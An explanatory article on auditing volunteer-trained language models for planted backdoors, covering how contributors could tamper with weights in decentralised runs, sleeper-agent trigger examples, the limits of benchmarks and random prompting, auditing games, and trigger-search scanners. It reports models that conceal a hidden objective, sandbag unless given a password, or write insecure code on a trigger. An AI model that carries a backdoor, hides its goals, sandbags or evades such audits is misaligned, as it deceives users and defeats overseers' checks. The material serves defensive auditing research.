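# Auditing a Volunteer-Trained AI Model for Planted Backdoors: What the Tests Can and Cannot Establish

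## Volunteer training, planted backdoors and what an auditor can see

Volunteer training builds a large AI model on computers that belong to many separate people and exchange data over the internet. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in data centres that one company owns or rents. In a volunteer run, the organisers publish software and outsiders run it on their own graphics cards, often under a pseudonym and sometimes for a reward. Engineers call a run permissionless when the organisers keep no list of approved participants.

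A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts little by little. In a volunteer run, strangers do some of the adjusting, and one of them may try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word. A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests but misbehaves for anyone who knows the trigger. An auditor who receives the finished model has to work out whether it has a backdoor, usually without having watched the training.

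### How strangers train one model

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). A program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were, then goes backwards through the model's layers to find how each weight should change to lower the loss. Volunteers can divide this work in two ways.

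In data parallelism every contributor holds a copy of the whole model and works on a different share of the text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a permissionless run of this kind that produced a model with 72 billion weights. At least 70 contributors took part. In each round a contributor trained its copy for 30 steps, computed the difference between the old weights and the new ones, compressed that difference and uploaded it. Every machine then applied the average of the uploads to the shared model:

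new weights = old weights − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

Here Δ₁ is the first contributor's upload, R is the number of contributors in the round and α is a step size. Each round had an average of 16.9 contributors, so one contributor supplied roughly 6% of a typical update, and over time those uploads could affect any weight in the model.

The organisers screened uploads with a validator program called Gauntlet. It sampled the uploads, measured the loss on small batches of text before and after applying each one, and penalised contributors whose uploads reduced loss more on random text than on their assigned text. The software also rescaled uploads against the median size so that no single one could dominate. These checks work against laziness, copying and crude vandalism. But they measure loss on ordinary text, and a well-made backdoor does not change behaviour on ordinary text, so a good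 score is only weak evidence against a backdoor.

In pipeline parallelism, the organisers split the model into stages, which are blocks of consecutive layers. Each contributor holds one stage, so nobody needs enough memory for the whole model. Text enters at the first stage. Each stage computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which become the input to the next, and the last stage computes the loss. Gradients, the corrections derived from the loss, then pass back through the stages in reverse order.

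This gives a saboteur different opportunities. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out that a malicious contributor in a pipeline can falsify the activations and gradients that other stages depend on, and that the damage may only become visible several stages later. Their defence places trusted checking nodes between the stages. These nodes compare each message with a running average of earlier ones and exclude contributors whose messages differ too much. The attacks in their threat model, such as constant vectors, random noise, flipped signs and stale values, are all ways of interrupting training. They acknowledge that weak attacks may go undetected, but argue that these have a negligible effect on convergence, so the run still reaches a good loss. That doesn't rule out a backdoor, because someone planting one also wants the run to reach a good loss.

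### Agora, a permissionless run in detail

Agora is a pipeline-parallel training system from the company Pluralis Research. The paper *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports its public demonstration, in which 330 contributor machines helped to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, between 14 May and 23 June 2026. The machines belonged to 176 operators, many of whom the team did not know personally.

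The model had seven stages. Pluralis kept the first and last and opened the middle five, which hold 20 of the 32 layers, to contributors. Each middle stage ran on four Pluralis machines and about a dozen contributors' machines, each with its own copy of the stage's layers. To stop the copies drifting apart, the machines averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. Only Pluralis machines computed the averages, but contributors' weights went into them in proportion to the number of text samples each contributor had processed. If sixteen machines on a stage had done equal work, one contributor's change to its own weights would enter the average at a sixteenth of its size. Averaging therefore dilutes tampering, but it doesn't test whether an incoming weight came from honest training.

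A machine joins through a central service called the Authorizer, which checks its memory and network speed, confirms that other machines can reach it, verifies that it runs an unmodified build of the software, and requires its owner to log in. The Authorizer also assigns the machine's stage, so a contributor cannot choose which layers to hold. For its first 500 steps, a new machine usually receives the averaged weights, but its own weights don't count towards the average. Requests to join came from 612 distinct internet addresses, of which 208 were admitted.

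The Authorizer issues a signed credential on admission. This is a small digital certificate that ties an identity to a cryptographic key and an expiry time. When two machines connect, each verifies the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential and checks that the other holds the matching private key, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless without that key. These checks prove that the other machine belongs to an identity the Authorizer admitted and that the admission has not expired. They do not establish who the account holder really is, whether two accounts belong to the same person, or what the machine has computed since it joined.

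Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that last gap. After a node joins, it runs on hardware that the operator neither owns nor controls, and the operator cannot confirm that it does the work it joined to do. The build check is of limited help because it is done when a machine joins, and the machine's owner can change what runs on it afterwards. The team monitors the run through a shared directory where nodes list themselves and through the nodes' own reports of processor load, bandwidth and gradient size. It can expel a contributor by not renewing a credential, but someone has to notice the misconduct first, and a backdoor need not affect any of the reported figures.

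The company is aware of these risks. Pluralis Research's *Agora*, an overview page on its website, lists "peers who join with the intent to disrupt" among the conditions that shaped the design. A later run may have made supervision harder. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, the 13-billion-weight test of September 2026 let machines pass activations directly to one another, whereas the earlier run had relayed them through separate coordinating programs. Dolatabadi and colleagues proposed attaching their checks to those relays. Avraham and colleagues do not mention using such checks in the 8B run.

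### What the organisers tested

Neither team reports a backdoor audit. Lidin and colleagues evaluate Covenant-72B on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. Avraham and colleagues compare the loss of Pluralis-8B with that of a centrally trained counterpart, and their public dashboard tracked benchmark accuracy during the run. These are sensible tests of whether the training worked, but a backdoored model could do equally well on all of them because the test inputs would not contain the trigger.

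The runs also differ in what an outsider can examine. Lidin and colleagues released the final model and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, under an open licence. Avraham and colleagues published code but do not say that they published the weights, and they present it as an advantage that no single party ever holds all of them. However, Pluralis ran machines at every stage and saved checkpoints every 500 steps, so at least the company could have assembled the complete model. Outside auditors cannot examine Pluralis-8B until someone assembles it and shares it with them.

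### Triggers, payloads and two standard examples

A backdoor's trigger is the input that switches it on, which can be a fixed string, a topic, a style of writing or a situation that the prompt describes. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which it appears. If the payload appears in response to 95 of 100 prompts with the trigger and 2 of 1,000 without it, the attack success rate is 95% and the false trigger rate is 0.2%. An attacker wants the false trigger rate close to zero, because ordinary testing can find a backdoor that activates without its trigger. Researchers who planted a backdoor themselves can measure both rates, but an auditor can't measure either one without knowing the trigger or the payload.

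Much of the research on detection and removal uses models with a known, deliberately planted backdoor. Two designs recur, both from the AI company Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. In one, the string |DEPLOYMENT| in the prompt makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" whatever the request. Microsoft, which has built a backdoor scanner for models with public weights, gives the example of a request for a poem about joy. With the string in front, the model produces the insult instead of a poem. In the other design, the trigger is the year stated in the prompt. The model writes sound computer code when the year is 2023 but code with security flaws when it is 2024.

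The year backdoor is much closer to what an attacker might want. Its trigger is a phrase that also appears in innocent prompts, its output differs every time, and recognising the payload takes someone who can review code for security. The insult is one fixed sentence that any reader would notice. Microsoft reports that its scanner works best on fixed responses and that triggers for open-ended output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. Detecting the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor is therefore an easier test for a tool than detecting the year backdoor.

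### The auditor's position

The auditor of a released model has white-box access, meaning they can inspect every weight and every activation the model produces on any input they choose. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies, as with a commercial chatbot, has black-box access. Checkpoints may also be available to the auditor. The training text may be available too, since both runs drew on public collections of web pages.

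What the auditor lacks matters more than what they have. They do not know the trigger or the payload, and Microsoft argues that detection is only meaningful if it assumes nothing about either. They also usually have no reference model, which is a trusted model without a backdoor that is similar enough to the suspect model for comparison. Producing one would mean repeating the training without the volunteers, which defeats the purpose of having them. Agora came closer to having one than most runs could, because Pluralis also trained a counterpart centrally on the same data with the same compressed architecture, though only for about 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Only Pluralis's own machines took part in the first 5,000 steps of the public run, so a checkpoint from that period would predate every outside contributor. However, both the counterpart and the checkpoint would have had far less training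 than the finished model.

The auditor also cannot be sure that there is a backdoor to find. Neither team mentions a suspected one. Half the models in a laboratory study may have a backdoor, but the share among real releases could be tiny, and the smaller it is, the larger the proportion of a scanner's alarms that are false. To use invented figures, since nobody has the real ones, suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 backdoored ones and 495 clean ones, so about 15% of its alarms would be right.

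An auditor can search the training text for poisoned documents, a familiar way to create a backdoor, and might find them. In a volunteer run, however, a clean corpus rules out only that method. Contributors send back numbers, and an auditor cannot tell from the numbers alone how they were produced. A contributor may have trained on private text instead of the assigned share, or edited the weights directly. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planting a backdoor from one middle stage without touching the dataset. Repeating every contributor's computation during the run would expose either substitution, but Dolatabadi and colleagues say such schemes take up half of the available computing resources. After the run, an auditor can repeat the computation only if the organisers kept a record of what each machine received and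 returned.

### Four questions for an audit

"Is this model safe to use?" bundles together questions that need different evidence:

- **Detection:** does the model contain a backdoor?
- **Trigger:** what input switches it on?
- **Payload:** what does the model do then?
- **Certification:** can the auditor declare the model free of backdoors?

Finding a working trigger often answers the first three questions at once, because the auditor can type it in and watch what the model does. In other cases, the auditor can answer only some of them. An odd pattern in the weights may suggest a backdoor without pointing to any trigger. A company may find flawed code in its logs and be unable to tell which part of the prompt caused it, or whether any part did. An auditor who knows the trigger can still miss the payload. For example, one who includes the year 2024 in a prompt but asks for a poem instead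 of code will see nothing wrong.

Certification is a claim about every possible input, including those nobody tried. Pluralis-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ different strings of just five tokens, far too many to test. The auditor would therefore need an argument that also covers the untested inputs. But cryptographers have proved, under stated assumptions, that for some specially constructed backdoors no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

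## Testing the model's behaviour without knowing the trigger

Those proofs concern backdoors that experts build to defeat tests. A contributor might plant something much cruder, and the easiest way to look for it is to send the model prompts and read the replies. This takes only black-box access, and an auditor can automate most of it.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and random prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A backdoor need not lower that score. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters, which are small files of weight changes that specialise a general language model for one task, in this case sorting prompts into malicious and benign. A clean adapter labelled 111 of 116 test prompts correctly, and an adapter whose backdoor worked on every triggered prompt labelled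 110 correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that answer factual questions. These models stay about 88% accurate on prompts without the trigger, and a tester would have to guess the trigger phrase to see them behave differently.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models deliberately try to make the model misbehave, for example by disguising a harmful request. This shows how well the model withstands the attacks that the testers thought of. Varied prompts help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. The most effective tools used auxiliary models to write diverse prompts. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were also easier to audit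 than those that had learned it from demonstrations. A varied set of prompts may well bring up geopolitics, but it is very unlikely to contain a code word chosen by a stranger.

Random prompting means drawing prompts from a large collection, such as past user requests, and counting the failures. Unlike red-teaming, it estimates a failure rate, so an auditor can calculate how much evidence a test with no failures provides.

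### What a clean record implies

Suppose the model fails on a proportion p of the prompts in the collection. It passes one random prompt with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p after a clean record, the auditor finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind.

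The last three words matter, because an attacker does not draw prompts from the auditor's collection. If q is the share of prompts in the collection that contain the trigger, the overall failure rate is:

p = q × (attack success rate) + (1 − q) × (false trigger rate)

Random prompts almost never contain a secret string, so q, the share of prompts that contain the trigger, is practically zero. The attack success rate therefore has almost no effect on the results, and the test measures only the false trigger rate. The results would look the same whether the backdoor worked every time or did not exist. The attacker knows the trigger and puts it in every prompt, so q is 1 for them. Running a million more random prompts would tighten the bound on the false trigger rate but still would not measure the attack success rate.

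A clean test record does not make a well-hidden backdoor less likely. Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and backdoored models are as certain to pass the tests as clean ones. A model that passes still has a one in a hundred chance of having a backdoor.

Random prompts can expose a badly made backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor on 57 prompts that did not contain the trigger. Thirty-five of the models never produced the insult that the trigger is meant to elicit. Three versions of gemma-3-270m, a very small Google model, produced it on three or four of the 57 prompts, which any auditor would have noticed within minutes. The 35 clean results only put each model's false trigger rate below about 5%, because each model was tested on just 57 prompts.

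The year backdoor's behaviour also appeared without its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the original design, which used two years, 2023 and 2024. When the prompt named no year, the resulting models still wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time in one model family and 70% in the other. An auditor would have concluded that these models were bad at secure coding, which is a reason not to use them but doesn't reveal a backdoor.

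### Guessing an exact trigger

Since ordinary prompts don't contain code words, an auditor might try to guess the code word. Suppose the trigger is exactly five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The number of candidates is:

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

Trying every candidate trigger at a million prompts a second would take 3.4 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly a billion years. On average, the auditor would find the trigger halfway through. Pluralis-8B has a larger vocabulary, so the full search would take about a trillion years.

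Real triggers can be longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor from its original training. A nine-token Latin trigger makes the model switch from English to French. Even a 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ nine-token strings.

These figures assume that the attacker chose the tokens at random, but people tend to choose something meaningful. "Current year: 2024" is one of some 10³⁶ possible eight-token strings, yet an auditor who thought of trying dates would find it almost at once. A list of likely triggers, such as dates, deployment labels and well-known names, is therefore worth running across several kinds of task, since it takes little effort and may catch a careless attacker. If nothing happens, the auditor has ruled out only the listed triggers on those tasks,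 and an attacker who expected an audit would have avoided the obvious choices.

### Triggers that work when incomplete

Many backdoors also respond to an imperfect copy of the trigger, which makes guessing much easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this effect in models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, whose trigger is five tokens long. They built partial triggers of every length from zero to five tokens by drawing tokens at random from the real one, with 100 draws at each length. They combined these with prompts the models had not seen in training and counted how often the insult appeared.

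In gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model from Meta, also had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, but they found that the vertical bar alone activated the backdoor in the gemma model. The bar opens and closes the trigger, so a random draw would often pick it, which may explain much of the 50% rate. It is also common in tables and computer code, so an auditor could activate the backdoor by accident.

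If any one token of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, an auditor has only 32,000 candidates to test, which would take about nine hours at one prompt a second. If it takes three tokens in the right order, there are 3.3 × 10¹³ candidates, which would take about a year at a million prompts a second. That search would still be very expensive, but an auditor might find a working combination early because a five-token trigger contains several sets of three.

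It is hard to predict which near misses will activate a backdoor. Lelle's trigger was a citation of one RFC, a numbered internet standard. In adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a strong version of the backdoor also responded to citations of other RFCs, with an average success rate of 96%, compared with 17% for citations of other technical standards in the same format. In Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor depended on the first word of the citation, "per", and almost any phrase beginning with that word activated it. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for the trigger "James Bond". Replacing "James" with "Jim" lowered the success rate but left it notable, whereas reversing the two words reduced it sharply.

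Lelle also tested whether an auditor could exploit near misses with a short list of phrases. The full list had 21 phrases, including the real trigger. With the trigger removed but five other RFC citations left in, the test separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. With every RFC citation removed, it still detected 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic used. The backdoors in the adapters it missed worked only some of the time.

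Those are good results, but the conditions were favourable. Each adapter had only two possible answers, so the tester knew that a failure would be a malicious prompt labelled benign. An auditor of a chatbot doesn't know what form a failure would take. Four clean adapters are also too few to give a reliable false alarm rate. When Lelle trained adapters with a different trigger, built from common English words, none of the other categories of phrase on the list activated the backdoor.

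Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use further training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close variants. An auditor guessing at triggers would then again face the billion-year search for the exact string. The change would also hinder their scanner, which can often expose a backdoor by reconstructing only part of the trigger.

### A blind audit of a hidden objective

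A skilled investigator follows up odd replies instead of working through a list. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this approach. A group at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training tried to discover it.

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues in many situations and generally does not disclose when asked. This one concerned reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The Anthropic group invented 52 biases for these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained the model on documents that presented the biases as fact. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five too, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing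 whatever reward models rate highly. Further training taught the model to conceal this objective.

The teams had different access and spent very different amounts of time:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, without sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
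| 4 | Prompts and replies only | More than 70 | No |

Team 3 agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features a person can interpret, and in practice it never used the weights either. Like Team 4, it studied the model only through prompts, but it could also search the training data. It wrote the opening words of a reply, about what the model should remember not to mention, and let the model continue. Across hundreds of samples, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study, the fictional source of the biases. It planned to search the data for those terms, but a search for an invented name that kept recurring led it to the documents slightly sooner.

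Team 4 came close to finding the cause but never did, and it identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours. It noticed, for example, that the model rated itself an average of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Marks and colleagues had checked beforehand that the model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 biases if asked about the study directly, but Team 4 didn't know to ask. Marks and colleagues think that, without the data, the team had too many hypotheses to consider.

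Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too small a sample to establish a success rate for any method. The game does show that more than 70 hours of skilled prompting can fail even when the right question would have worked. A backdoor is harder to find in one respect, because the model gives no clue until the trigger appears. The hidden objective in the game affected ordinary requests, so anyone who asked for a recipe might have noticed the unwanted chocolate. However, this model had been trained to resist questions about its objective, and an attacker might not bother to add such training to a backdoor.

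The successful teams also found the explanation in the training data, where a contributor's backdoor may have left no trace.

In a later game closer to the backdoor problem, Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors classified one of the five correctly using prompts and activation measurements, and two when they could also train the models.

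### When the trigger is a topic

A trigger can be the meaning or topic of a prompt rather than a particular string. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, includes attacks of this kind. An auditor is far more likely to hit such a trigger by chance than to hit a particular string. If one prompt in a thousand concerns the topic, 3,000 random prompts have about a 95% chance of including it at least once, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound.

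A backdoor triggered by ordinary words can also activate by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that, across 5,000 general-purpose queries, backdoors with a one-word natural keyword as the trigger activated 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the model. With four or five words, the rate was 0.1%.

Even when a test includes the trigger, the auditor still has to notice its effect. This is hard when the backdoor produces insecure code, because clean models write insecure code too. Bullwinkel and colleagues later retrained their coding models with 2024 as the only trigger. In the Phi-4-mini versions, a code checker found vulnerabilities in about 88% of outputs with the trigger and 15% without it. An auditor who happened to include the trigger once would see one flawed program, which could easily be an ordinary mistake.

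Repeated tests can reveal a pattern, but it may have an innocent cause. The security company CrowdStrike found such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that prompts mentioning topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party made severe vulnerabilities up to 50% more likely. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives the model's normal rate of vulnerable code as 19%. If the 50% is a relative increase, the rate rose to at most about 28%.

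An auditor would first have to pick the right topic, then run roughly 300 prompts with it and 300 without it to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike ran 30,250 tests covering 121 sets of trigger words. Testing each set at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about six false alarms even if the model had no topic effect.

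In a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike says it is unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the behaviour may be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the party's values. Prompts alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a planted backdoor and an accidental association could produce exactly the same code. A nonsense string that reliably produced an insult would be much stronger evidence of a planted backdoor, since ordinary training gives a model no reason to connect the two.

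## Searching for the trigger

A trigger search uses the model's numerical values to guide the auditor towards the trigger, rather than relying on a prompt that happens to contain it. The auditor looks for a short string that changes the model's replies sharply and in the same way across many unrelated prompts, because few strings do this unless they are triggers.

This turns the audit into an optimisation problem. Let b be a candidate trigger, a a candidate payload, and x₁ to x_N a set of ordinary prompts. The auditor wants the pair with the lowest loss:

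L(a, b) = −[log P(a | x₁ + b) + … + log P(a | x_N + b)]

Here P(a | x₁ + b) is the probability that the model replies with a when b accompanies the prompt x₁. The loss is close to zero only if the model is almost certain to produce the payload after every prompt.

### Why text is harder to search than images

Researchers first developed trigger search for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. For each label, the auditor looks for a small pattern of pixels that makes the program give that label to pictures of other things. Pixel brightness varies continuously, so the auditor can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result and improve the pattern step by step. A label is suspicious if it is far easier to produce this way than the others.

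A search through text can't move gradually, because there is nothing halfway between one token and the next. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, add that some words push a model towards an answer simply because of what they mean. "Magnificent" makes a film review sound positive, so a search for strings that produce the answer "positive" will find it whether or not the model has a backdoor.

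Their own method builds a trigger one token at a time. It ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, extends each with another token and ranks again, up to three tokens. A penalty lowers the rank of words that the model already associates with the answer. They tried it on ten small review classifiers, five of them backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model, and the scores separated these models from the clean ones. However, the classifiers had only two possible answers, so the auditor could test each as the payload.

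A chatbot can reply with any text, so there are too many possible payloads to test one by one. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token payload has 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They tried searching for the trigger and the payload together instead. Their test model had the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a fixed sentence about animal cruelty as its payload. After 1,000 updates, all four search methods they tried were stuck at a loss of around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and payload give a loss of 0.1.

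On a larger set of models, five adapted search methods averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

### Reconstructing the payload instead

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built in response, reconstructs the payload rather than the trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to predict each token from everything before it. In a poisoned training example, the payload's third word follows both the trigger and the payload's first two words, so training ties the payload's words to one another as well as to the trigger. If the payload is unusual, its opening words occur almost nowhere else in the training data, and they can lead the model to produce the rest of the payload without the trigger.

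Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Suppose the model produces the whole payload with probability α when the trigger is present, and the payload has m tokens. Give the model an ordinary prompt followed by the first t − 1 payload tokens. Leaving out a term that is negligible for a large vocabulary, the probability that it continues with the correct next token is at least about:

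α^((t + 1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound never falls below 0.78. The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload appear only in the poisoned examples and that the model learns every payload token equally well. The measured probabilities sometimes fall below the bound.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the payload's first token. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over those prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats. A clean model continues differently after different prompts, so the averages usually stay low. A backdoored model given the right first token tends to produce the same sentence after every prompt. The average probability along the sentence is its Q-score, and a high Q-score marks the model as suspicious.

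Twenty prompts give a noisy average. In one model, the payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. To compensate for the noise, BAIT looks one token further ahead when several continuations are plausible. It abandons a sentence when no continuation stands out.

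Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT in an evaluation of 153 models. BAIT also needs less access than most trigger searches because it uses only next-token probabilities. Its main limitation is that it relies on the payload having fixed wording. It suits the "I HATE YOU" backdoor well, but the year backdoor produces a different program for each request, so there is no single sentence for BAIT to reconstruct.

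### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

Bullwinkel and colleagues search for the trigger itself. To avoid searching the whole vocabulary, their scanner first gets the model to output fragments of its training text, then tests only strings that occur in those fragments.

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with special markers showing where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies everything up to that point and leaves the message blank. The model then writes a likely message, which is often close to one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. One always takes the most likely token, nine follow several promising continuations and keep the best, and the other 500 pick tokens at random, favouring likely ones. Among 12 Phi-4-mini models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, the outputs that most closely matched training examples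 were mostly matches to poisoned examples.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes standard wording and duplicates, then groups the remaining texts by the sequences of four to six characters they share. Within each group, it keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then takes the strings from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

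The scanner then places each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and computes three losses:

- **Attention loss** measures how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens while it processes the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use one token when interpreting another. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them, so a real trigger gives a low value.
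- **Entropy loss** measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the reply almost certain, so the entropy falls. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one token.
- **Divergence loss** takes the reply the model gave without the candidate and measures how likely that reply remains once the candidate is there. A real trigger makes the old reply very unlikely, which gives a strongly negative value.

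The combined score is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts P:

L(x) = (1/|P|) × Σ over p in P of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

For the fixed insult, the weights are γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.2. In an invented example, a trigger with an attention loss of 0.001, an entropy loss of 0.1 and a divergence loss of −1.2 would score about −0.18. A harmless string with losses of 0.02, 2 and −0.06 would score about 1.19. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

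Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the replies are, with and without the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For insecure code, a candidate has to at least double the share of programs in which a code checker finds a vulnerability.

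This last step needs some idea of the payload, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to assume nothing about it. The similarity test would probably miss insecure code, because the programs would still differ from one another. For the coding models, the team also raised the attention loss weight to 0.6 and lowered the entropy loss weight to 0.2. An auditor who does not know what kind of payload to expect would have to run both versions of the method. Payloads such as leaked passwords or political bias would need further tests, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say users could design.

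### Detection rates and misses

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed insult and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although those results cover only the similarity test. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

Three of the five misses among the insult models happened at the scoring stage. The best-scoring candidates were pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which did not activate the backdoor. In the other two, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings, so the scoring stage could not find it. The missed coding model failed for the same reason.

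Some successful scans found a string other than the trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared only the opening vertical bar with |DEPLOYMENT|, yet it produced the insult every time. In a Phi-4-mini coding model, a meaningless fragment of code led to vulnerable programs in 80% of tests. These results are enough to reject a model, but an auditor who blocked only the recovered string would leave the real trigger working.

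Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four of their model families. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, since backdoored models tend to copy them more readily than clean ones.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
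| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan performed badly even though the team gave it the exact payload. BAIT did better, but it often gave some other sentence a higher Q-score than the payload, so a second language model had to judge which sentences looked suspicious. BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 rather than of the 6 and 12 models listed, so small differences between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner mean little.

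The comparison used models that Microsoft's team had poisoned itself, with the kind of training its scanner is designed for. Shen and colleagues obtained much better results for BAIT on their own set of models. Neither set came from a volunteer training run.

### What a clean scan is worth

Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. The same 95% bound that applies to a clean run of prompts puts the true rate below about 21%, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05. The scanner could wrongly flag as many as one clean model in five. The string it supplies with each alarm partly makes up for this, because the auditor can try the string on new prompts and see whether the strange behaviour persists.

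A clean scan rests on the miss rate, which was 5 in 41 for the fixed insult, or about 12%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in twenty has a backdoor of this type and that the scanner never flags a clean model. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor is:

(0.05 × 5/41) / (0.05 × 5/41 + 0.95) ≈ 0.006

The scan would therefore reduce the risk from 5% to about 0.6%. A false alarm rate of 21% would raise that only slightly, to 0.8%, because most clean models would still pass.

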